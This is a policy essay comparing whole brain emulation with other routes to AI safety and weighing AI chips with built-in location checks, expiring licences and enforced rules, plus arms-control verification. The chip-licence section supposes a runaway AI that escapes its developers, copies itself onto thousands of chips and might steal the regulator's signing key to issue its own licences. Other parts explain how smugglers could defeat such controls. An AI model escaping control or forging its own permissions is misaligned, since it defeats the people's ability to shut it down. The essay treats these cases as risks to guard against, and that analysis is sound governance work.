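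Models of brains lag behind maps of their wiring. In 2024 a group at Berkeley used the wiring of a fly's brain to predict how its neurons respond to sugar, and the results roughly matched recordings from real flies. But the researchers had silenced most of the model brain so that it wouldn't interfere. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems said it had connected an emulated fly brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years. The company calls the fly "still very much a work-in-progress" in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026).

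Two weeks after Eon's announcement, other researchers showed that a network based on a worm's wiring could also control a virtual fly's body, as described in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. If machine learning can make a worm's wiring work in a fly's body, then lifelike movement is poor evidence that anyone has emulated the animal's own brain.

Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain exist, but they are not emulations. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips at 1/120 of real speed. They had no map of the brain's wiring, so they extrapolated it from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. They also gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the real number of synapses.

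Schons guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation will cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one will cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He calls these guesses optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so a large grant could change these dates. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they wouldn't be copies of one trusted person. He became interested in emulation as a way to make AI safer, but is now less certain that it would help, because AI is developing so quickly.

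### Bostrom's three advantages

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom examined three reasons for thinking emulations would be safer than AI designed from scratch and found problems with all of them. *Superintelligence 27* summarises his analysis.

The first supposed advantage of emulations is that people would understand them better than designed AI, because people have long experience of how humans behave. But nobody has experience of humans whose brains are easy to edit, as emulations' brains would be. Engineers can also design an AI to be understandable, whereas the brain did not evolve to be.

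Emulations might also inherit human values. However, preserving someone's values may require a more accurate copy than doing profitable work does, so companies could start using copies that don't fully preserve those values. Human values also aren't obviously a good template. People are often cruel, and there are few historical examples of someone gaining enormous power over others and using it well.

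The last hope is that emulations would make the transition slower, because at first they would be faster and more numerous than people but not much cleverer. Bostrom wasn't sure it would be slower. A slow transition would give people more time to respond, but it would also give several rival groups time to get the technology, and he thought competition among them would be dangerous too.

Developers might also learn enough from brain research to build AI that borrows some of the brain's methods long before they could copy a whole person. This "neuromorphic" AI might have neither the values of a faithful copy nor the clarity of well-designed software, and Bostrom thought that getting it first would probably be bad.

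Even if emulations arrive first and all goes well, somebody may later build superintelligent AI. Humanity would then go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. The transition to AI might be easier than if it had come first. Emulations would already think fast and exist in large numbers, so AI would be a smaller advance, and whoever developed emulations first might have enough of a lead to build AI carefully.

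Suppose, with invented numbers, that building AI directly carries a 10% existential risk and that the transition to emulations carries 5%. Developing emulations first then lowers the total risk only if it cuts the later risk from AI to less than 1 − 0.90/0.95, or about 5.3%, a reduction of nearly half. Bostrom concluded that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk is unclear.

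He thought promoting emulation made more sense for someone who doubts that people can learn to control AI and who worries less about neuromorphic AI, rival powers and a second transition. It also makes more sense if emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time, because a modest push could then change which comes first. If emulation were decades behind, the same push would achieve little.

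### Slow computers and secure ones

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that developing emulation earlier is probably safer, because computers would be slower. If the first emulation needs a whole data centre to think at human speed, the world has some time to adjust while computers improve. But if that much computing power is already cheap when emulation arrives, the emulation's owner could run millions of copies at once. This is Bostrom's worry about hardware overhang applied to emulations.

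They also suggested, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. More scans would then be ready when emulation first worked, so the initial population of emulations would be larger.

The risk from whole brain emulation depends heavily on computer security. An emulation is a program, so anyone with enough computers can run it, and anyone who can steal computing time can run more copies. Eckersley and Sandberg expect emulation to be comparatively safe if owners can protect their computers, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal. Publishing research methods also seems safer than keeping them secret if computers are secure, but may be more dangerous if they aren't. They tentatively favour open research and free software.

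Their advice on openness considers what people might do with finished emulations. It looks worse if the main danger comes from unfinished ones.

### The knee curve

A critic of emulation research recently argued that the research is harmful by default, even though a finished emulation would be very good. In the critic's view, an accurate copy of a human would be an AGI with roughly human values. It could make itself more intelligent and then find a way to protect humanity from other, less friendly AI. This would be risky, because the copy might damage its own values or be corrupted by power, but the critic thinks the risk would be worth taking.

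The trouble is what researchers would produce on the way. The argument goes as follows:

1. A brain has many features that an emulation must copy, and some are much harder to study than others. Electrical signals that last milliseconds are easier to model than changes in gene activity that last days.
2. Researchers will therefore succeed with some features long before others, and will have partial emulations before a whole one. A partial emulation need not talk or think. A very accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count, if it captured something that makes brains powerful.
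3. AI developers can use a partial emulation even if it isn't human. They can combine it with their own methods, train it on useful tasks and scale it up.
4. A project that solves between roughly 5% and 95% of the problem therefore speeds up dangerous AI without providing a safe alternative. Most projects that make serious progress will end up in that range.

The critic calls this a "knee curve" because a graph of the benefit would slope down most of the way and then bend sharply up near the end. It is an extreme case of partial success being worse than none.

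One way researchers might try to avoid the dip is to use machine learning to fill in whatever they can't measure. But finding something that works is easier than finding what the human brain does, so the result would become more capable and less human. The critic imagines a copy that behaves like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges as its artificial learning rules take over. Building such a copy would also show AI companies how to turn brain data into better AI.

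Researchers could instead copy the brain without trying to understand it. A perfect scanner would make this possible in principle, but in practice they would have to test their methods on small pieces of brain and build partial models to find their mistakes. Anyone who could copy a whole brain could also copy a piece of the cortex, the outer layer that does much of the brain's learning and reasoning.

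A secret project might keep its partial results from AI developers, but a large staff would have to keep the secret for many years. Emulating a brain without the slow changes that let it learn would avoid the most dangerous knowledge, but the critic thinks an emulated person who can't learn would be about as useful as today's language models.

One commenter objected that AI companies are making rapid progress without help from brain research, so leaks would hardly matter unless governments banned advanced AI. The critic replied that during a ban, emulation research would be a hidden form of AI research and would help undermine the ban. The critic added that the case for emulation assumes human brains can do something important that AI can't yet do. If so, whoever nearly finishes an emulation will have put that ability into a computer, where others can take it.

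The second reply is strong, but it applies mainly to programmes that make a lot of progress. The critic accepts that neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI, and attributes this to brain research not yet having produced much worth using. That may be right, but it also means that a small grant today probably does little harm, because it is unlikely to get research as far as the dangerous discoveries.

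The critic lists conditions that would make some emulation research worthwhile:

- Emulation turns out to be fairly easy, or possible in one jump without useful partial results.
- A copy of only the brain's electrical activity is useful and easy to make.
- AI developers find partial emulations much harder to exploit than expected.
- Another group has already discovered how the brain learns but hasn't yet turned this into dangerous AI. An emulation project would then have little left to leak, and it might be worth racing to finish.
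- Some research, such as mapping the wiring, helps without revealing how the brain learns.

### The dispute over brain maps

Steven Byrnes agrees that a project to build a complete human emulation would probably do harm. But he has argued since 2023 that mapping the brain's wiring would be good for AI safety, and he is enthusiastic about some mapping projects.

Byrnes's case depends on dividing the brain into two parts. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning method, which AI developers would be eager to copy. Other regions, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, include the hypothalamus and produce innate drives such as hunger, loneliness and compassion. If researchers knew how the brain makes people care about one another, they might be able to give an AI a similarly good disposition.

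He expects a wiring map to reveal little new about the cortex. Scientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, and a map shows a brain at one moment, whereas learning happens over time. He expects a map to be more useful for studying the drives, which involve a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each with its own peculiar function. Researchers carefully describe only about ten more of these groups each year, and at that rate, describing 3,000 would take 300 years. A map would help them choose which groups to study first.

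Byrnes also doubts that anyone could profit from copying a brain without understanding how it works. He says that even the fastest computer can't run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time if it has to simulate every transistor. Someone who understands the rules can rewrite the game in a few lines of code, but a wiring map doesn't include those rules.

The critic partly accepts this. A mapping project alone wouldn't produce an emulation, and the critic isn't sure how much it would help AI developers. But a map of a whole mouse brain would include the cortex, and somebody might build a crude copy, enlarge it and train it until it was useful. The critic also doubts that knowledge of innate drives would help much with alignment.

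New work on fish counts somewhat against Byrnes's view. Januszewski and Jain report that researchers combined a wiring map of part of an elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other data to study how the circuit learns. They call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. A snapshot of a brain's wiring can therefore reveal something about learning when scientists combine it with other evidence. But this circuit is specialised and resembles the cerebellum, not the cortex, so AI developers may learn very little from it.

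The two also disagree about how much acceleration of AI to accept. The critic would accept almost none, and thinks strong social norms and treaties could delay AI considerably. Byrnes considers a long delay very unlikely and thinks people need to make progress on alignment in the meantime. He hopes for a basic map of the human brain by about 2040 or 2050, and thinks researchers must start now because each step takes years.

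### Would emulations arrive in time?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* is pessimistic for a different reason. It predicts that AGI will arrive within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, but that human emulation is decades away without AGI's help.

AGI could speed up the analysis, but some steps would still take time. Lab-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before researchers can use them to study how neurons change. Researchers would then have to scan and emulate at least one mouse to check that they were collecting the right information, because scanning a human brain destroys it and can't be repeated. Preparing and scanning the human brain would take another two to four months, even with thousands of microscopes in parallel. One estimate of the total is about six months if nearly everything goes right and more than a year if it doesn't, and AI would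 probably be well ahead of brain emulation by then.

Emulations would also be expensive to run. By one estimate, each would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100s (a common AI chip), mainly to hold the state of 170 trillion synapses in memory. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. The emulation might think up to five times as fast as a person, so an hour's worth of human thought would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. One per cent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 20 emulations.

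Eckersley and Sandberg's reasoning implies that this expense has an advantage, because 20 emulations thinking at roughly human speed would change the world gradually. But the expense also means that hardly anyone would choose an emulation for ordinary work. Its value would have to come from being human, and the author doubts that being human would make it valuable. Developers can examine an AI's internal workings and test it at length, whereas nobody knows whether a person would stay trustworthy after waking up as software. Researchers can also learn about human values more cheaply by studying living people.

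The author therefore thinks emulations could reduce risk during the arrival of AGI only if governments agreed to stop improving AI until emulations were ready, and kept their agreement.

### Risk reduction per billion dollars

The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would reduce existential risk by 0.3 basis points (0.003 percentage points) per billion dollars. At that rate, the $100 million would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by about 1 in 330,000.

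The calculation multiplies several guesses:

1. If AGI is five years away, all the emulation research done before then would save about one month of the work that remains afterwards. The $100 million would be about 30% of the spending, so it would save 0.3 months.
2. Saving 0.3 months matters only if the ban on AI would have collapsed in exactly that interval. Suppose emulations take 12 months to build and the ban has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month. The chance that it lasts 12 months and then collapses in the next 0.3 is about 0.3 × *h* × e^(−12*h*). This is highest when *h* is 1/12, at 0.9%. The timing probably won't be so convenient, so the author uses 0.3%.
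3. There is a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all, and a 10% chance that governments could then agree on a ban. Together these give 1%.
4. In that case, having emulations before the ban collapsed would reduce existential risk by 10 percentage points, or 1,000 basis points. The author calls this generous.

The result is 0.003 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 0.03 basis points for $100 million, which is 0.3 per billion. The first $10 million would be more cost-effective, at 1.5 basis points per billion, and the author thinks a grant of that size might be worth making. Spending $1 billion would achieve only 0.05 basis points, because such a small field couldn't use the money quickly.

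Nobody knows these inputs well, and if three of them were each too low by a factor of three, the answer would be 27 times too low. The estimate also counts only the benefit, which is a bigger problem. An appendix, written mostly by the AI model Claude, separately estimates that the same $100 million would bring advanced AI forward by about 0.8 days. This assumes that neuroscience accounts for 3% of AI progress and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. The author calls this acceleration negligible and thinks neuroscience most likely contributes nothing to AI progress.

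But the benefit is also tiny, at 0.03 basis points. If each lost year of preparation adds 1 percentage point of risk, as McAleese guessed, and each year of earlier arrival avoids 0.08 points of other risk, then arriving 0.8 days earlier adds a net 0.19 basis points or so, more than six times the benefit. On these figures, the grant would do slight harm. It would break even if a lost year of preparation added only about 0.22 percentage points of risk.

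### Three sets of assumptions

The formula from the second section can show what would make emulation research worthwhile. Every row of the table uses the same values for *c* and *x* (1 and 0.08 points a year) and assumes that an emulation finished in time removes 10 points of risk, after allowing for misuse and careless reactions. The rows differ only in the chance of finishing in time and the effect on AI. The first row uses the memo's figures, and the other two use invented numbers.

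| Assumptions | Chance of making the difference in time (*p*) | Expected advance of AI (*q* · *d*) | Harm, in points | Benefit, in points | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million now, on the memo's figures | 0.003% | 0.8 days | 0.0019 | 0.0003 | +0.0016 |
| A large programme that probably stalls partway, as the critic expects | 1% | 6 months | 0.46 | 0.10 | +0.36 |
| The same programme under a long ban on advanced AI, after others have learned how the brain learns | 10% | 5 weeks | 0.09 | 1.00 | −0.91 |

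Only the third programme reduces risk, mainly because it has a better chance of finishing in time and partly because it has less to leak. It would reduce risk by 0.54 points even if it still brought AI forward by six months, but it would roughly break even if it leaked less and had only a 1% chance of finishing. To reduce risk on these values, a programme that is certain to bring AI forward by a year needs a more than 9% chance of finishing an emulation that would otherwise come too late.

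Such a high chance probably requires a ban that lasts decades, or one that begins after AGI exists and lasts at least a year while AGI helps with the research. The critic's worry about undermining a ban applies here too, because if the research made the ban more likely to collapse, it would be less likely to finish in time.

Byrnes's mapping project doesn't need to end in an emulation, so it doesn't need a ban. Suppose it brought AI forward by an expected two days, adding about 0.005 points of risk. It would break even if it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an insight into human drives that cut the risk from AI by 5 points. This test is much easier to pass than the one for a complete emulation, provided the map reveals more about compassion than about the cortex.

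## AI chips with built-in controls

A project to emulate a human brain would probably need a long ban on advanced AI, which could work only if governments knew who had enough computing power to break it. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by Nvidia. Some politicians and researchers therefore want manufacturers to build controls into the chips. Software that reports a chip's location would probably reduce existential risk slightly. A licence that a government can refuse to renew could reduce it much more, but could also help that government hold on to power permanently.

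### Reporting location

A server in a known place can check that a chip is nearby by timing its reply. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its circuits and sends back. The signature proves that this particular chip replied, and the reply time limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. Signals cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away by fibre, and no more than 750 kilometres away by any route.

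Suppose a data centre in Singapore buys a chip and someone smuggles it to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. A signal sent by fibre from a server in Singapore to the chip and back now takes at least 45 milliseconds. The smuggler can slow the reply down but can't speed it up, so they can't make the chip appear closer than it is. To cheat, they would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in another device in Singapore, which would then reply in the chip's place.

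*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia's own version, Fleet Intelligence, combines signal delay with other server data. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

Location reports could lower existential risk by making it harder to smuggle chips to China, where the US restricts sales. Chinese developers would then have less computing power, and American developers would have a longer lead, which would give them time they could use to work on safety. The effect depends on how much of China's computing power comes from smuggled chips. If a laboratory's computing power quadruples every year, as Gan assumed for his leading laboratory, losing 10% of it sets the laboratory back by about four weeks,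 and losing half sets it back by six months. If each year of preparation lowers AI risk by 1 percentage point, as McAleese guessed, four more weeks would lower it by about 0.08 points.

The last step in this chain is the weakest, because a longer lead reduces risk only if the leader slows down, and a rival that falls further behind may become less careful.

### Limiting how chips are linked

Developers train a large model on many chips that must keep exchanging results. A manufacturer could let each chip exchange data quickly with a fixed group of others and only slowly with anything outside that group. Someone who secretly bought many small groups could then use each one separately but would struggle to combine them to train a large model.

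For example, suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each update takes two bytes per parameter, or 2,000 gigabytes. If groups can exchange only 1 gigabyte per second, one exchange takes 33 minutes, and 100,000 exchanges take more than six years. With links 400 times as fast, the 100,000 exchanges take about six days.

This control should lower the risk that a careless or malicious group secretly trains a dangerous model, without affecting smaller projects. But researchers have found ways to train models with far fewer exchanges. In the example, making only one exchange for every 500 would cut the six years to less than five days, even over the slow links. The control also does little against someone who steals a finished model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

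American export rules used a cruder version of this idea in 2022, when they restricted fast chips that also had fast links. Nvidia responded with a chip for China that calculated just as fast but had its link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. A year later, the US restricted that chip too.

### Licences that expire

Manufacturers could also design chips to stop or slow down without a current licence. They would build in a clock or counter and a way to check a regulator's digital signature. The regulator would then send each chip a signed licence to run for, say, another 30 days.

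If an AI escaped its developers' control and copied itself onto thousands of chips, the regulator could shut those chips down by not renewing their licences. With 30-day licences and evenly spread expiry dates, half of the chips would stop within 15 days and the rest within 30. The regulator could also use this power to disable stolen chips or enforce a pause in AI development.

Thirty days is a long time to wait for a runaway AI to stop. Daily licences would shorten the wait, but then a one-day failure at the regulator could shut down every licensed chip in the world. The regulator would also have to find out which chips the AI was using. And an AI good enough at hacking to escape might steal the regulator's signing key and issue its own licences.

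### Enforcing an agreed set of rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers a more ambitious design called a FlexHEG. A second processor, the guarantee processor, sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It can prove to outsiders what the chip has done and guarantee what it will do. The design is flexible because the people in charge can update the rules after the chip is sold. One rule might bar training runs above a certain size until the developer has passed agreed safety tests.

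The main hope is that this would let rivals slow down together. Two governments may both think the race to superintelligence is too dangerous but keep racing because each expects the other to cheat. If the chips on both sides enforced the same limit, neither government would have to rely on the other's word. Aarne and Petrie think such guarantees could also reduce malicious use and the risks from military AI.

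They accept that some people would still get hold of small numbers of uncontrolled chips, but they don't expect this to matter much, because the most powerful models are probably the most dangerous and need the most chips. An international body would have to keep a register of chip factories and large data centres, and intelligence agencies would look for secret ones.

### How the controls could fail

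A country wants the locks on its own nuclear warheads to work, but the owner of an AI chip may be the person its lock is meant to restrain, and has years to study the lock in private. Aarne and Petrie worry that someone could corrupt the manufacturing process, divert chips to a secret data centre and tamper with them there, or secretly tamper with them in a data centre that inspectors know about. They doubt that existing commercial security modules would be good enough, because companies rush their chips to market and plan for weaker attackers than governments.

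A government might also suspect that the designers had left themselves a secret way in. People have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival countries design the controls together and make one another justify every choice. Failing that, each of two rival blocs could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would lock down whenever the two processors disagreed. They think the plan could remain viable even if this doubled the cost of the security from 5% to 10% of the cost of the chip.

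Doubling the processors stops either bloc from secretly approving something forbidden. But it also lets either bloc shut down the other's chips, because a wrong answer from one processor is enough to do so.

The best-known precedent is the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. Police with legal authority to tap a call could get both halves. Every call carried a block of data that identified the chip, and the receiving chip checked a 16-bit code to make sure nobody had faked the block.

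In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try fake blocks until one passed. There were only 65,536 possible codes, so a computer could find one that passed in under an hour on average. The user then had strong encryption that the police couldn't break. Hardly anyone outside the government bought the phones, and foreign customers had especially little reason to want a phone that American agencies could tap. The plan ended within about three years.

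Blaze's attack was fairly harmless, because it let users escape the control without letting strangers listen to their calls. A similar flaw in a chip licence would let some chips run without permission. A flaw that let anyone who found it switch off other people's chips would be much worse.

### Who holds the switch

Even a licensing system that worked perfectly could be abused. A government that controlled the licences for another country's chips could threaten to let them lapse during a trade dispute or war, and that country might depend on AI for its hospitals, banks and army. Aarne and Petrie warn that a bloc designing the licence mechanism for another's chips could include deliberate flaws that might let it restrict those chips in unexpected ways.

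The larger fear is lock-in. The argument that strict control of computing power risks permanent authoritarian rule goes roughly as follows:

1. Dictators need the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse. Advanced AI could do these people's jobs and never refuse.
2. A government that licenses every powerful chip decides who else may have advanced AI. It can deny AI to its opponents and keep it for itself.
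3. Dangerous models will need fewer chips as methods improve, so the control has to spread. If the number fell threefold each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years and two in ten. Inspectors who began with a few data centres would end up in people's homes.
4. If the control covers the whole world, no free country is left outside it to compete with the regime or shelter its opponents.

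The third step makes a modest policy dangerous, and it is hard to answer. A regulator could instead use the early years to prepare defences and then let the control lapse, but only if it were willing to give up its power.

The argument is less convincing about what would happen without the control. A few companies already own a large share of the world's AI chips, and the winner of an unregulated race to superintelligence could also entrench itself. A government can already shut down a data centre on its own territory by cutting off the electricity. A licence mainly adds the ability to do this abroad, quietly or to one customer at a time. *M* in the formula should therefore measure only the lock-in risk that the control adds to the considerable risk that would exist without it.

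Aarne and Petrie propose safeguards for FlexHEGs that would require several approvers, or a large majority, to consent to any rule change and would make each change expire after a limited time. If the approvers could not agree on new rules, the chips could fall back on a baseline set that would work like a bill of rights.

A majority rule can do much of the work of a veto. Suppose there are five approvers, each with an independent 20% chance of backing an abusive change and a 90% chance of backing a good one:

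| Approvals needed | Chance that an abusive change passes | Chance that a good change passes |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 67% | more than 99.9% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 92% |
| All five | 0.03% | 59% |

These figures assume that the approvers decide independently, but five allied governments might well agree to abuse a sixth. The two agencies that each held part of the Clipper chip's key belonged to the same administration, so splitting the key offered little protection against a president who wanted to misuse it.

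The choice of baseline matters as much as the voting rule. A country can escape a strict rule by blocking its renewal and waiting for it to expire if the baseline allows almost anything. If the baseline is strict, a country can demand concessions by threatening to block renewal, which would leave everyone else's chips restricted. Aarne and Petrie consider extending a rule's lifetime while the approvers disagree, which would reduce the problem but also let a bad rule last longer.

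Under Vitalik Buterin's d/acc, protection should not depend on central control, so a licence held by one government would not qualify. A FlexHEG with many approvers comes closer, though someone still has to choose the approvers.

### Buyers who go elsewhere

Customers who don't trust a controlled chip may buy a different one. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a weakened chip it had designed to comply with American export limits. The chips could allegedly be tracked and shut down remotely, as Schneier notes in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. The regulator published no proof, but it could point to American lawmakers who were calling for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building them in would help hackers, and cited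 the Clipper chip as a warning.

Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there last quarter. Fear of backdoors can't explain all of this, because China also wants to help its own chipmakers and the US has restricted what Nvidia may sell. But the summons came before any American law required built-in controls, so even a proposal to require them can give a government a reason, or an excuse, to discourage purchases.

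China's distrust matters little for chips it isn't allowed to buy, but distrust among customers in other countries matters more. If controlled chips made up 90% of the world's supply and a third of their buyers switched to uncontrolled ones, the controlled share would fall to 60%. A limit on dangerous training then couldn't be enforced on the other 40%, which would probably be in the hands of the people most eager to avoid it.

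### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have so far focused on the location of chips. In 2025 Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that he planned a bill that would have regulators track exported chips and would stop chips from starting up without a proper licence. The Chip Security Act, which he and seven other House members introduced that May, dealt with location, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

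The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips abroad. The mechanism must reliably show, as far as is practicable, whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Regular audits or stocktakes at the buyer's site also count, so the mechanism need not involve signal delay. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners who know when the auditors are coming can hide the evidence. That is a fair criticism of any inspection without surprise visits. A September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found signal-based checks the most cost-effective option.

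A draft of the bill forbade features that weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The draft also postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down remotely, until after a feasibility study. The bill would therefore mainly track chips rather than disable them.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could implement the tracking, though they never put anything in writing. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which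 supports the bill, says that Nvidia had already called location software "technically feasible to develop".

Nvidia's conduct is better evidence than either account. On 30 November the company announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI computing power, to use Fleet Intelligence (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). So tracking is feasible for cooperative customers, but it is unclear whether it works against a skilled smuggler who tampers with the chips.

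Nvidia has also changed its position on whether the diversion of its chips to China is a problem. In October it called the diversion "a drop in the bucket" next to the computing power China already has. On 3 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said no company could stop smuggling alone. Both of Nvidia's claims may be true, since smuggled chips could be only a small share of China's supply. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, has traced chips to China through universities and through Southeast Asia.

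The bill's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By July lawmakers had moved to include it along with two other measures, and Beijing denounced the package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One of those two measures would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict chip-making equipment. Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last one needed, agreed on 3 December to attach all three. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text or voted on it.

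Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would prevent an advanced chip from connecting until someone had verified its licence to operate.

### The seven questions for location and licensing

| Question | Location reporting | Remote licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nvidia already requires it of some customers, so a law mainly extends it | Companies are unlikely to adopt it without a law |
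| Benefit | Makes smuggling harder, which may slow some developers by weeks | Could stop a runaway AI or a forbidden training run |
| Partial success | Each chip that reports is harder to smuggle | Careful owners obey while others use unlicensed chips |
| Hostile use or abuse | Could reveal where data centres are, but can't stop them | Whoever holds the signing key can shut down rivals |
| Spillover and timing | Develops secure keys and software that licensing also needs | Gives other countries a reason to hurry their own chip industries |
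| Behavioural response | Smugglers may rent chips abroad instead | Buyers may choose chips without a switch |
| Reversibility | Governments can drop the requirement and owners can remove the software | The holder of the key may refuse to give it up |

The formula can show that one control reduces risk on net while the other adds to it. The numbers in the table below are invented, except for the 0.08 points, which come from the earlier estimate of a four-week delay. The table leaves out spillover.

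| Control | Chance that the push makes it work (*p*) | Risk removed (*B*) | Share lost to reactions (*r*) | Risk from misuse (*M*) | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | 30% | 0.08 | 25% | 0.01 | −0.015 |
| Licences from one government | 10% | 2 | 40% | 1.5 | +0.03 |
| Licences that several rival governments must approve | 5% | 2 | 10% | 0.5 | −0.065 |

On these numbers, licensing by one government does net harm, even though it removes 25 times as much risk as location reporting. Shared control is less likely to succeed because rivals have to agree first. It still produces the best result of the three, since buyers have less reason to leave and no single government can abuse the system.

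Location reporting looks worse if it leads to licensing. Both need a secret key that owners can't extract and a way for the chip to communicate with an authority, so a country that already has location reporting can add licensing more easily. Foster's plans suggest this is a realistic path. In the example, a working system of licences from one government adds 0.3 points of risk, so a location law that made such a system 5 percentage points more likely would lose its whole benefit. A law that made the shared system just over 1 percentage point more likely would roughly double the benefit.

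## Tools for verifying agreements

Verification tools make it likely that other countries will notice if one breaks an agreement, whereas a chip with built-in controls can stop its owner from breaking it. Governments have used seismometers, satellites and inspectors to check limits on nuclear weapons since the 1960s, and researchers are now designing equivalents for AI. These tools could lower existential risk by letting rivals accept limits they would otherwise refuse. But they can also expose secrets that help an attacker, and weak tools can give people false confidence.

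### Why the chance of detection matters

Suppose countries A and B can each race to build a dangerous technology or hold back. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If neither side can see what the other is doing, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back.

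Now they agree to hold back, and each has a chance *d* of discovering the other's secret project in time to start racing too, which leaves both with 1. A cheater can expect 5 × (1 − *d*) + 1 × *d*, or 5 − 4*d*. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating is the worse choice once *d* is above 50%. Tools that raise *d* from 40% to 60% therefore make the agreement possible, but tools that raise it from 10% to 40% don't.

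Neither country in an agreement has to trust the other. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint on AI is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is holding back too.

The more there is to gain from cheating, the better the tools have to be. If a secret success were worth 9 instead of 5, *d* would have to exceed 75%. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) notes that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less checking than a complete ban, because hidden weapons matter more when the other side has none.

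Slow projects are easier to catch. If spies have a 10% chance each month of noticing a secret project, they have a 98% chance of noticing one that lasts three years, but only a 47% chance of noticing one that lasts six months. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, and relied on spies and newspapers to check compliance. They never agreed on limits for aircraft, partly because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers.

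### Seismometers and test bans

When the US and the Soviet Union began to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests in the late 1950s, the difficulty was telling underground explosions from earthquakes. A one-kiloton explosion in hard rock shakes the ground about as much as a magnitude 4 earthquake, and more than ten thousand earthquakes of at least that size occur each year. The Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites, but the Soviets regarded compulsory inspections as espionage.

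Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that by early 1963 the dispute between the Americans and the Soviets came down to the number of inspections allowed each year. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. They gave up on banning all nuclear tests and signed a treaty that year against tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which still allowed them to test underground.

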